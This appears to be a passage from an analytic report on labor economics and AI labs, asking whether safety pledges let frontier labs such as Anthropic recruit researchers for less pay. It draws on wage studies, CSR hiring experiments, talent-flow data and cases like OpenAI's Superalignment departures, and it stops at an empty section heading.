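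This seems unlikely to happen among frontier labs. Their results depend heavily on computing power and rare skills, and a careless lab with enough money can buy both. Most of their researchers probably work hard for reasons unrelated to safety, such as ambition or curiosity. A lab with a good safety record might still find it easier to trust its staff with sensitive work, but that is a smaller advantage than the one Brekke and Nyborg describe.

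### What scientists give up to do science

Economists have had trouble finding compensating differentials in wage data. Williams describes a 1977 study by Robert Lucas, who combined descriptions of more than 14,000 jobs with a survey of hourly earnings. Repetitive work paid more, as the theory predicts, but jobs that required physical strength tended to pay less. Charles Brown reviewed such studies in 1980 and found some clear support for the theory but also an uncomfortable number of exceptions.

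The likely reason is that more capable people can earn more and trade some of that extra pay for better working conditions. Healthcare Economist's *Labor Economics* (2012), a blog post, quotes Rosen making this point to explain why low-paying jobs tend to be the worst ones. Good jobs then look well paid even if each person who holds one turned down more money. Likewise, high average pay at Anthropic doesn't show that its researchers gave up nothing, since other labs might have offered the same people more.

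Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing job offers made to the same person. Many postdoctoral biologists receive several offers before they accept one, and differences in ability between people do not affect a comparison of one person's offers. Jobs with more opportunity to do science came with lower salaries, even among offers from non-university employers. The result depended on comparing each person's own offers, which supports Rosen's explanation of why simpler studies fail.

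Stern's biologists are the closest match to AI researchers in this literature, since both groups have scarce skills and a choice of employers. But publications also help a biologist find the next job, so accepting lower pay may have been partly an investment in future earnings. It is harder to see how working for a careful lab would raise an AI researcher's future salary.

*The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, partly separates these motives. Respondents said how much more an industry job would have to pay if the employer restricted publishing. Their answers varied widely, and some would have given up publishing for no extra pay. Those who valued publishing mainly for their careers wanted less compensation than those who wanted to advance knowledge. More able and better-trained scientists wanted higher compensation.

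If AI researchers are like the scientists surveyed, the people a lab most wants will also be the most expensive to recruit when they dislike its conduct. A lab with a good reputation would then save the most on its best researchers. However, the survey measured what scientists said they would do, and people can be more principled in a questionnaire than when choosing between real offers.

### Experiments with socially responsible employers

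Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, observed real choices on two websites where people take short online jobs. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, she posed as a company and recruited 500 workers in the United States, of whom 434 remained in the final sample. A control group of 92 received no information about the company's charitable giving, and the other 342 read one of four messages about it. Each worker then stated the lowest payment, from nothing to 30 cents, that they would accept for a one-minute task. Burbano drew a payment at random and gave the task to those who had said they would accept that amount. Since workers' answers did not affect the amount on offer, they could not gain by exaggerating.

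The control group wanted 15.8 cents on average and the others wanted 14.0, a difference of 11% that was only marginally significant. The effect was much clearer among workers with perfect approval ratings from previous employers. Without a message, these workers wanted about 7 cents more than other workers, and the message removed about 6 cents of that premium.

In Burbano's other experiment, a real start-up hired workers on Elance, where jobs typically paid hundreds of dollars. Workers who learned about the company's social responsibility bid 44% less than those who did not. Elance experiments have to use smaller samples, so the 44% figure may be less precise than it sounds, but the reduction did not disappear when the sums were larger.

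Survey answers from Mechanical Turk workers suggest that they saw a company's charitable giving as a sign that it would treat them fairly. Even a selfish person wants a fair employer, so a safety pledge could appeal to researchers who care little about catastrophic risk but expect a careful lab to be honest about pay and credit. The lab would then save money on salaries without getting a more safety-minded staff.

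Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up a data-entry firm to find out what kind of worker such a message attracts. They advertised jobs on Craigslist in 12 American cities and emailed details to more than 1,100 people who responded. Each email offered either $11 or $15 an hour, chosen at random. Some versions added four sentences saying that the firm served charitable clients, such as projects to educate underprivileged children, and charged them only its costs.

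The four sentences raised applications by 24%, while raising the wage from $11 to $15 raised them by 32%. Hedblom and colleagues then hired a random selection of applicants for ten days of data entry. Every worker got a reminder of the firm's charitable work on some days but not others, whichever email they had received. This let the researchers separate the message's effect on who applied from its effect on how people worked. The people the message attracted were faster and more accurate, and their output cost roughly 25% less per unit. They also valued their free time more, which made them harder to persuade to work.

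A social message can have worse effects once people are at work. For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021), List and Momeni hired more than 3,000 workers and found that 20% more of them shirked their main duty when the firm introduced socially responsible activities. List and Momeni attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done good allow themselves to behave worse elsewhere. If AI researchers reacted the same way, working for the most careful lab could make some of them less careful.

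Nyborg (2014) reviewed evidence from surveys, employment registers and laboratory experiments in *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?* and concluded that many people prefer a responsible employer and will accept a lower wage to work for one. Firms with a reputation for responsibility do pay less. In the experiments, responsible firms attracted more cooperative people, who cooperated even more when those around them did.

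Burbano points out that earlier research comparing wages at nonprofits and ordinary firms produced mixed results, and that lower wages at responsible firms could mean those firms attract less productive workers. The same objection applies to the register data. Her experiments and those of Hedblom and colleagues are stronger evidence on this point because the message was randomly assigned. But the jobs were brief and low-paid, and nobody had to turn down a career elsewhere to take one.

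### Whether high pay drives out motivated applicants

In the model of two labs, higher pay doesn't make any motivated researcher leave. The 80 who would join for less money still join, and the average valuation falls only because another 20 join too. But when places are limited, some motivated researchers lose theirs to the new applicants. If the safer lab has 80 places and chooses at random from the 100 applicants, it will hire on average 64 of the original 80 and 16 of the 20 attracted by the higher salary.

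Studies disagree about how much an employer should worry that higher pay will attract people who care only about their own earnings. Nyborg sees low pay as a useful filter because it deters these people, while those who want a responsible employer may tolerate it. Hedblom and colleagues found that higher pay improved the pool of applicants. Workers recruited at $15 an hour produced so much more, and made so many fewer mistakes, that each unit of output cost nearly the same as at $11. The higher wage and the charitable message also worked better together than separately.

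The studies disagree partly because they looked at different things. Nyborg was concerned with motivation and cooperation, while Hedblom and colleagues measured speed, accuracy and willingness to work. Someone can enter data quickly and accurately without caring about children's education. An AI lab that raises pay might similarly attract more capable researchers who care less about safety. This would matter less for an engineer who repairs the lab's data centres than for a manager who decides whether a model is ready for release.

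A rising share of indifferent newcomers could also weaken the commitment of colleagues who joined for the mission, since the laboratory experiments in Nyborg's review suggest that people cooperate more when others do. None of these experiments ran long enough to show whether that happens over several years at a growing firm.

### Selecting for purpose at the highest-paying lab

Dario Amodei has himself raised concerns about new staff joining Anthropic for the money rather than the mission, a source told Axios in *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. People online quickly mocked him. The engineer Gergely Orosz found the complaint strange coming from a company that reportedly pays more than any other AI lab, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries*.

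*Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports base pay of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, before any shares. Anthropic had more than 500 vacancies at the time, with about 90 in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering. If hiring dilutes the mission, much of that may therefore happen outside research, among people whose work has little direct effect on how the company handles catastrophic risk.

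Even highly paid researchers could be giving up money. A researcher who turned down $5 million from Meta to take $3 million from Anthropic would give up $2 million, even if Anthropic's average pay were the highest in the industry. To see whether such choices are common, an economist would need the competing offers each researcher received, as Stern had for biologists, but the labs don't publish them. Orosz's objection is still reasonable for staff who had no better offer, and they probably far outnumber the researchers Meta tried to recruit.

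Anthropic also tries to select for motivation with a "culture interview." Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that every candidate must take it and that the interviewer is an employee nominated by colleagues. One applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Others remembered a milder question about safety measures that might reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a fixed script.

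In the two-lab model, interviews could restore the sorting that high pay removed. Suppose the safer lab has 60 places and all 100 researchers apply. The average valuation among those hired would be $700,000 if interviewers could perfectly identify the most committed applicants, and $500,000 if they learned nothing about commitment. With real interviews, the average would fall somewhere in between.

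It may be closer to the lower figure, because applicants can claim to be devoted to safety without giving anything up. Candidates already pay for coaching, and the question about worthless shares is now public. On Blind, a site where employees post anonymously, one person wrote that they had told the interviewer they would not be happy if the shares fell to zero, and that the interviewer did not seem to like the answer. Applicants who read that post can prepare a better answer.

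Interviewers also ask candidates how they handled a moral dilemma in the past. Past conduct is harder to invent convincingly than a feeling about the future, especially if the interviewer asks for details. But a candidate can have handled the dilemma well and still have no interest in AI risk. The interview might be better at removing openly indifferent people than at finding those who would make a large sacrifice.

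It is unclear when Anthropic began asking about the share price. Two former employees said that the question used not to be part of the process, while posts on Blind mention it in 2025. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, has said that Anthropic has held culture interviews since its first day. If Anthropic added the question later, it may have done so because its shares had become valuable enough to attract people who would not otherwise have applied.

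Anthropic also refuses to negotiate over pay, according to Axios. Some employers would try to pay committed applicants less because those applicants would accept less. Anthropic's rule lets them keep the full difference between their pay and the least they would accept, so they have no reason to hide their enthusiasm. The company also gives up one way of learning how much they value its mission.

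Screening applicants cannot prevent their motives from changing later. Someone who joined for the mission may find it harder to support a pause once their shares are worth several million dollars. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces but doesn't remove their personal interest in the share price. If the price fell, they would still lose a large sum, and their chosen causes would lose more.

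### What carries over to AI researchers

No published survey seems to have asked researchers at frontier labs how much pay they would give up for a safer employer. The Next Web mentions a letter, signed by more than 1,300 lab employees, warning that AI development could outpace efforts to control it. By comparison, the Future of Life Institute found only fifteen current employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the many signatories of the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Signing a warning is much easier than changing jobs, so the letter shows that concern is widespread but not how much pay anyone would give up to act on it.

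The general pattern in the research probably applies to AI. People differ greatly in what they will give up for a purpose, some will give up nothing, and the most capable may care more than average. Burbano's two results would imply discounts of about $45,000 and $178,000 on a salary of $405,000, but there is little reason to trust either figure. A person who already has several million dollars can afford to turn down money more easily than a Mechanical Turk worker can, but the sums at stake are also large enough to change a family's life for generations.

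Besides money and safety, researchers care about access to computing power, influence over what their lab builds, and the freedom to choose their own technical approach, Axios found. Some expect AI to automate much of their work and want to earn as much as possible before their bargaining power declines. A lab with plenty of computing power and valuable shares will attract researchers with these priorities, whatever it has pledged on safety. So a researcher's decision to join Anthropic does not by itself show how much safety mattered to them.

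A charity donation is also less controversial than a safety pledge. Few data-entry workers object to educating children, but some people who worry about AI think that working at any frontier lab makes matters worse. They might place a negative value on a job even at the safer lab, and a higher salary might not persuade them to take it. The two-lab model leaves them out, although they may be among the most safety-minded researchers.

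Rosen's workers avoid dirt for their own comfort, whereas a safety-minded researcher may want the whole industry to become safer. Such a person could join the less careful lab to try to change it, or could donate its extra $200,000 a year to safety research elsewhere. Besley and Ghatak consider donations an imperfect substitute for working on a cause, partly because people value their own involvement and partly because a donor cannot be sure how others will use the money. But if the researcher would contribute little at the safer lab, and the money would support a capable person who otherwise had no funding, the donation could do more than the researcher's own work there. The higher-paying lab may therefore employ some people who care about safety as much as anyone at its rival.

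## What the data on moves between labs show

If safety pledges sort researchers, a lab with a good reputation for safety should gain more people from its rivals than it loses to them. The most widely quoted evidence comes from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through LinkedIn. SignalFire (2025) found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and that the ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic had become an attractive employer, but these ratios exaggerate its advantage, and LinkedIn profiles don't record why people moved.

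### How SignalFire made its figures

SignalFire's retention rates for the labs come from public LinkedIn profiles, where people enter their own employers and dates. SignalFire took employees who had joined a lab at least two years earlier and calculated the share still there at the end of their second year. That share was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people leave at a steady rate, the labs lose about 11%, 12%, 18% and 20% of their staff a year, respectively.

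Burleigh (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*, describes the 80% as the rate for people hired over the last two years. That would be much easier to reach, since many of those people would have joined only months before.

Anthropic's rate is based on few people. The company had 85 employees at the start of 2023, so the group that SignalFire could follow for two years probably numbered fewer than 200. In a group of 150, chance alone can move the rate about six points either way. Anthropic's two-point lead over DeepMind could therefore be luck, but its 13-point lead over OpenAI is probably real. Meta's 64% covers the whole company, because its AI division has no LinkedIn profile of its own, so we can learn little from it about AI researchers there. SignalFire left out xAI and DeepSeek because they were too new.

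LinkedIn data also miss some departures for a while. CTech notes that people seldom update their profiles promptly after a layoff or retirement. Researchers who resign in protest with no new job to announce probably delay too, so the departures most relevant to this report may be the slowest to appear in the data.

SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were each hiring two to three engineers for every one they lost. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautioned that Anthropic and OpenAI were too young for anyone to judge their retention well.

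### Why a flow ratio misleads

Suppose lab A employs 2,000 people and lab B employs 500. In one year, 40 people leave A for B and 5 leave B for A. The flow ratio is 8 to 1, but A lost 2% of its staff to B and B lost 1% to A, so an employee of A was only twice as likely to switch. The ratio is four times higher than that because A has four times as many employees.

SignalFire did not publish the number of moves or the headcounts behind its ratios. It probably compared numbers of people rather than rates, since it attributed part of the DeepMind ratio to the size of DeepMind's team. Based on headcounts in The Information, OpenAI was between 2.6 and 4.4 times as large as Anthropic during 2023. A ratio of 8 to 1 would then mean that an OpenAI employee was, on average, about two to three times as likely to move to Anthropic as an Anthropic employee was to move to OpenAI.

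Some of the remaining gap comes from vacancies. OpenAI began 2023 with 375 people and added 395 that year, while Anthropic began with 85 and added 215. If nobody preferred either lab, both lost the same share of their staff, and leavers spread across employers in proportion to hiring, the ratio of moves from OpenAI to Anthropic to moves the other way would be (375 × 215) / (85 × 395), or 2.4 to 1.

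That leaves a factor of about 3.3 for everything else that made Anthropic more attractive, including its safety pledges. The calculation is crude because it uses all staff instead of engineers and net growth instead of hires. Still, it suggests that size and growth explain a good part of the ratio, but not all of it.

Small numbers make such ratios unstable too. If five people leave B for A in a typical year, the number could easily be two or nine in another year by chance, and the ratio would then be 20 to 1 or 4.4 to 1. The counts for the real labs may not be much larger. TalentProfile, a recruitment-data vendor, found only four organisations that had taken more than 15 former OpenAI employees since 2023: Anthropic, Meta, Google and Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati.

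### Newer figures from 2026

SignalFire found in its next annual report (2026) that the frontier labs' staffing was becoming more like that of large technology companies, with 9.2% of employees in recruiting and human resources. The report included no flow ratios or retention rates for individual labs.

The best newer source is an analysis by the British company Zeki Data, reported in August in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Zeki used public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. It left out managers, interns and non-technical staff, so its figures describe researchers better than SignalFire's do. The table shows Zeki's growth rates and hiring ratios alongside SignalFire's retention rates.

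| Lab | Two-year retention, published 2025 | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 | Hires per leaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 152% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 27% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 97% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | – | 3 (2025) |

The number of people a lab hires for each one who leaves depends heavily on its growth. A lab that loses a share *a* of its staff in a year and grows by *g* must hire *a* + *g*, or 1 + *g*/*a* people for each one it loses. At 152% growth and an 11% yearly loss, Anthropic would hire about 15 people per leaver. If it grew at DeepMind's 27% and still lost 11%, it would hire about 3.5. The difference in growth could therefore produce most of the gap between the two labs even if their staff were equally content.

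The same formula, applied to Zeki's ratios and growth rates, implies that Anthropic lost about 7% of its research and engineering staff in 2025 and OpenAI about 21%. These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022, but they are consistent with SignalFire's finding that Anthropic retains staff better than OpenAI does.

DeepMind's position has weakened since the second quarter of 2023, when it was hiring about 12 people for each one who left. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta had declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice and did not have a strong reputation for caution, yet it attracted almost as many of them as Anthropic. If safety guided most of these people, Meta should have attracted far fewer of them than Anthropic.

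### Rival explanations for the flows

Anthropic differs from its rivals in many ways besides its pledges, and several of those differences could produce the same flows of researchers. We can distinguish these explanations only by checking what else we would expect to see if each were true.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is the main cause |
|---|---|
| Safety pledges | Safety-minded staff move more than colleagues with similar shares, and flows change when a pledge does |
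| Growth | The lab with the most vacancies gains from every rival, and gains less once its hiring slows |
| Expected gains on shares | People with all sorts of views join before a funding round or listing, and more leave once they can sell |
| Product success | Flows reverse when another lab's models take the lead |
| Computing power | Researchers go wherever they personally get the most |
| Location | Most moves stay within a city, and a new office draws staff from rivals nearby |
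| Non-compete terms | Researchers in London move less often, and after longer gaps, than those in California |
| Training programmes | The lab that runs one gains junior safety researchers, mostly from outside the other labs |

SignalFire itself credited Anthropic's success to its culture and products, citing autonomy for researchers, flexible working and Claude's popularity among software developers, but not safety. Five current and former DeepMind staff also left safety out of the reasons they gave Nolan for departures there, citing cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of owning shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies go public.

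Expected gains on shares could explain why people leave DeepMind for OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepMind's parent company has been publicly traded for a long time, and its value is unlikely to multiply the way a start-up's can. Expected gains explain less about moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, unless people thought Anthropic's shares had further to rise.

Product success could explain DeepMind's recent losses of researchers. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Google's best released model trailed those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Meta, according to the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Google had briefly led the rankings the year before. If its hiring recovered while it led and then fell again, that would be good evidence that researchers follow the best models.

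Some researchers may have left DeepMind because the job changed. The lab introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers and concentrated on its Gemini models. A former engineer told Nolan that people had joined a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." These researchers resemble the biologists in Stern's study, who accepted lower salaries for the chance to do science. They might well prefer Anthropic for reasons unrelated to its safety policy.

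Computing power doesn't easily explain DeepMind's losses, since Google has a great deal of it, though an individual researcher may get little. Location and non-compete terms cannot explain the ratio between OpenAI and Anthropic, which share a city and a legal system. They matter more for DeepMind. Fortune (2025) reported that rival labs were using strict non-competes to keep researchers. Such clauses would raise DeepMind's retention rate and reduce moves to Anthropic, so more people may have wanted to leave than the 11 to 1 ratio suggests. Anthropic has also been hiring closer to London. DeepMind made 49% of the hires that Zeki tracked in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki named Anthropic and Mistral as the main beneficiaries.

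Training programmes affect where safety researchers start their careers. The Anthropic Fellows Program funds engineers and researchers to work for four months on safety questions that Anthropic's staff propose. Anthropic says the program has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and that over 35% of those in past cohorts then joined the company full-time to work on safety. If all 200 had finished, that would be about 70 people, little more than 1% of Anthropic's staff but probably a much larger share of its safety researchers.

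Most fellows presumably come from universities or other industries, so they barely affect the flow ratios. But the programme can concentrate safety researchers at Anthropic even if none of them compared the labs' pledges, because a fellow has worked with the team for four months and both sides know what to expect. Anthropic says it has supported many more fellows to work on safety elsewhere, so other employers also benefit from the training.

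Some evidence suggests that safety influences these moves. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds that people who leave OpenAI tend to have a background in safety research and go to Anthropic or new ventures, while commercially minded people stay or return. But it studies a network of prominent people, including Anthropic's founders, whose reasons for leaving OpenAI may differ from those of the engineers who followed years later.

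Demand for jobs at Anthropic is also high. Gergely Orosz (2026) reports in *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2* that 51% of coaching requests at Interviewing.io are for Anthropic or OpenAI, and 16% are for OpenAI alone, which leaves 35% for Anthropic. Orosz suspects that Anthropic's "seemingly principled stance" has improved its image. That may be right, but applicants could admire the stance and still be applying mainly for the pay.

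### Meta's recruiting drive as a test of price against purpose

To staff a new superintelligence lab in the summer of 2025, Meta offered some researchers more money than almost any employee had ever earned. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made offers personally to people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. *What makes people say no to a $100 million job offer?* (MacLellan, 2025) reports that several sources confirmed signing bonuses of $100 million. If researchers at a safety-focused lab refused such sums more often than others did, purpose might be the reason.

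At least seven people had left OpenAI for Meta by August, according to Burleigh. Later counts vary because they depend on which moves reached the press. Keenable, an automated search tool, has produced four counts of named researchers who moved between frontier labs from January 2025 to August 2026. *Meta absorbed the largest frontier-lab talent flow since 2025* lists 20 moves, eight of them from OpenAI to Meta. *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025* lists 27, twelve of them from OpenAI to Meta. A third count lists 41, and *Half of all frontier-lab moves ended at Meta* lists 51. Nobody at Keenable checks the results, so they are useful mainly as a warning against trusting any single list.

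Dario Amodei said on a podcast that far fewer people had left Anthropic for Meta than had left other companies, though not "for lack of trying". He said some would not even talk to Zuckerberg. Amodei did not match the offers and attributed the refusals to belief in the mission. Sam Altman said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers. Both had an obvious interest in saying so, and neither said how many of their staff Meta had approached, so no one can calculate a refusal rate. Even with those numbers, a comparison could be inconclusive. If, hypothetically, 12 of 40 people accepted offers at OpenAI and one of 10 did at Anthropic, the acceptance rates would be 30% and 10%, but chance could easily produce the difference.

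TechRepublic's *Meta’s Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025) repeated a Wired report that several researchers at Thinking Machines Lab had also turned down offers from Meta, worth between $200 million and more than $1 billion. Meta disputed the account, saying it had made offers to only a handful of people there. The start-up was less than a year old and had no particular reputation for safety, so the researchers evidently had other reasons to refuse.

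Those refusals did not last. Andrew Tulloch, one of the founders, reportedly turned down $1.5 billion in the summer, a figure Meta disputes. He joined Meta that October for a package reportedly worth the same amount. By April, five members of the founding group were at Meta, three were back at OpenAI and one was at xAI, according to The Next Web (2026). Meta has also had trouble keeping its recruits, and Axios reports that several left quickly, some for OpenAI.

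Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, spoke to researchers who had received large offers. He told MacLellan that many were betting that their current employer's shares would rise. Others said they cared more about the mission and believed their work could shape the future of civilisation. That belief could lead someone either to a careful lab or to the lab they expect to build superintelligence first. Agrawal also thought that young companies appealed to idealists because, unlike Meta, they had not yet had scandals. Someone who would not work for Zuckerberg at any salary might therefore have been just as happy at OpenAI.

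Anthropic's staff had especially good reason to bet that their shares would rise. Shibu (2025), in *‘We Don’t Negotiate’*, reported that the company was close to raising money at a valuation of $170 billion, almost three times the $61.5 billion that Burleigh gives. By 2026 it was worth $965 billion, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. If an employee stayed in August 2025 and kept $18 million in unearned shares, those shares would have been worth over $100 million a year or so later, ignoring dilution from new shares. Refusing Meta's $100 million cost that person nothing in the end, though they could not have been sure of that at the time.

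Meta's very large offers persuaded some people and not others, as the theory of pay and purpose predicts. The hiring drive would have been a better test of whether safety pledges influence people's choices if Meta had approached people with similar shares at labs with different pledges, and if someone had recorded every offer.

### The prominent moves of 2026

Four well-known researchers changed jobs within about two months in 2026, and two of them went to Anthropic. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, announced on 19 May that he was joining Anthropic's pretraining team, which builds the basic capabilities of its models. The date comes from 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), a Chinese technology report. On 18 June Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini project, announced he was leaving for OpenAI. A day later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold,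 said he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic. In July Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, which she had co-founded, and The Information then reported that she was returning to OpenAI.

Neither Axios nor Nolan attributes any of these moves to safety. Weng said being a co-founder was affecting her health and she wanted a more focused position. She had once led OpenAI's safety work, but according to Axios her new job there concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Many people who worry about AI consider that one of its most dangerous uses.

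Shazeer's career suggests that caution can drive researchers away. He left Google in 2021 because the company would not release a chatbot he had helped develop, according to 钛媒体, and Google later spent about $2.7 billion to bring him back. A lab that holds back its products may keep safety-minded staff but lose people who want to see their work in use, and both effects would make its staff more safety-minded overall.

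Two colleagues from the AlphaFold project, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed Jumper to Anthropic. These count as three moves, but they may reflect only one independent decision. Nolan also reports that 13 of the 29 authors of the AlphaFold2 paper have left DeepMind, and that the lab had reassigned most of the original authors to other projects. Those reassignments are a plausible reason for Jumper's colleagues to leave that is unrelated to safety.

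The timing also fits the share explanation. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing for a stock-market listing. Karpathy had joined two weeks earlier, and Jumper followed less than three weeks later. OpenAI had filed confidentially by the time Shazeer joined. The timing doesn't prove that any of them moved for money, and people rarely announce all their reasons. A researcher who chose Anthropic partly for its safety record might not say so, out of courtesy to former colleagues. Researchers who resigned after a lab changed its policy have usually been more explicit about their reasons.

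### What a decisive study would need

Economists have mapped how AI workers move between companies but have not explained why they move. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026), Li, Zheng and colleagues used about 535 million employment records to trace moves in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They identified AI jobs by keywords in job titles and descriptions. The 10% of firms that attracted the most AI workers received 73% of the inflow in 2022, up from 55.8% in 2010.

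Li and colleagues also found that firms which had already hired many AI workers attracted slightly more new ones than their size alone would predict. In the United States, a firm with ten times as many past hires received about eleven times as many new ones. AI workers were therefore gathering at a few firms before most safety pledges existed. But on average, only 72.6% of the most central American firms kept that position from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% in the network of other workers, so Anthropic's present lead could also be temporary.

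*AI Spillover is Different* (2025) uses about 460 million American job records up to 2023. It links two firms if one has hired at least one AI worker from the other within five years, so one hire counts as much as fifty. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* compares countries rather than labs.

To measure how much safety matters to researchers choosing a lab, an economist would need data on their competing job offers, like the data Stern had for biologists. The economist would also need to know what shares each person would forfeit, what location and computing power each lab offered, and how worried the person was about AI before the move. Asking about that worry afterwards would be less reliable, because people tend to justify what they have already done. With these data, the economist could estimate how much pay researchers with a given level of concern give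 up for a stronger safety pledge, other things being equal.

Even then, there are so few frontier labs that the apparent effect of a strong safety pledge might come from something else about Anthropic, such as the popularity of Claude. An experiment could ask researchers to choose between pairs of imaginary jobs in which pay, computing power and the wording of the safety pledge varied at random. The choices would be hypothetical, but the random variation would separate the pledge's effect from that of Claude's popularity.

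A cheaper study could match LinkedIn profiles to the author lists of safety papers. Anthropic hired 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the past year. If it hired 50% of those who had published on safety, that would suggest safety researchers favor Anthropic more than their colleagues do, although Anthropic might also have more safety jobs to offer.

A sharper test would compare safety-minded staff with colleagues at the same lab whose shares vest on the same dates, before and after the lab changes a pledge. Suppose 3% of staff normally leave in a quarter, and a broken pledge doubles that rate among the safety-minded. The study would need about 750 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is probably more safety-minded researchers than any single lab employs. If their departure rate rose to 10% instead, about 190 people in each group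 would be enough. A study of one lab could therefore detect a large rise in resignations, but it could easily miss a smaller one in which the lab still lost some of its most concerned people.

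## What researchers did when labs changed their policies

No economist has yet compared departures before and after a lab changed a pledge, so the evidence comes from individual cases. These are easy to misread because somebody leaves soon after almost any announcement. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff in autumn 2026, and if it loses 7% to 11% of them a year, 30 to 50 people leave in an ordinary month. A resignation is evidence about a pledge only if the person gave the pledge as a reason, or if more people left than usual. Only a small minority of people who leave explain why in public, and they are probably not typical.

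### The split that created Anthropic

The most consequential departure from a frontier lab happened without an obvious breach of a pledge. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020, and roughly a dozen colleagues left around the same time to build Anthropic with him. OpenAI had not withdrawn its main public promise, made in its 2018 charter, to stop competing with any careful rival that came close to building human-level AI first.

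OpenAI had also set up a for-profit arm in March 2019, taken $1 billion from Microsoft that July, and given Microsoft an exclusive licence to its GPT-3 model in September 2020. Outsiders often say the Microsoft deal caused the split, but Amodei has denied it. He has said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that he and people he trusted preferred to pursue their own. He gave that account years later, as the head of a competitor, but it fits the fact that the group left with a shared plan. That plan also makes their departures closer to one joint decision than to a dozen separate ones.

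Anthropic's founders could not have moved to a lab with a stronger pledge, because there wasn't one. Anthropic did not publish its Responsible Scaling Policy until September 2023, so its early recruits must have relied on what they knew of the founders.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, with four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Because that was a fixed amount, it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more chips. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, and Jan Leike led the team.

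Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike both announced on 14 May 2024 that they were leaving OpenAI. Three days later Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team the same week. Fortune reported soon afterwards, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised it, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. By 28 May Leike was doing similar work at Anthropic.

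This case fits the idea that a broken pledge causes a researcher to leave better than any other. The lab promised a specific quantity, the person who was supposed to receive it said he hadn't been given enough, and within two weeks he had joined a lab with a more detailed safety commitment.

Even so, OpenAI staff had several other reasons to lose faith in the company that spring. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 before changing sides. His farewell message expressed confidence in OpenAI, and a month later he founded Safe Superintelligence. In the week Leike resigned, reporters revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, then said that Altman had misled the board about safety and had not told it in advance about the launch of ChatGPT. Lazzaro (2024) suggested that distrust of Altman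 might be helping Anthropic to recruit. Anyone who left because they distrusted Altman was reacting more to his conduct than to the company's promise about chips.

A rough count suggests that the losses went well beyond the best-known researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI that spring, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company had once employed about 30 people on the long-term dangers of very powerful AI, and that about 16 remained. He described people giving up one at a time, with no organised walkout. SignalFire's retention rate for OpenAI implies that around 18% of staff normally leave each year, which would be five or six people out of 30. At that rate, a loss of 14 would very rarely happen by chance. However, Kokotajlo is a critic of OpenAI, and his figure depends on whom he counted. OpenAI had also dismissed at least one member of the group.

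Several of them went to Anthropic, including John Schulman, another OpenAI founder. Schulman said he wanted to focus on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, but he denied that OpenAI had failed to support that work. He left after about six months and then joined Thinking Machines Lab, which had no comparable safety policy.

### One week in February 2026

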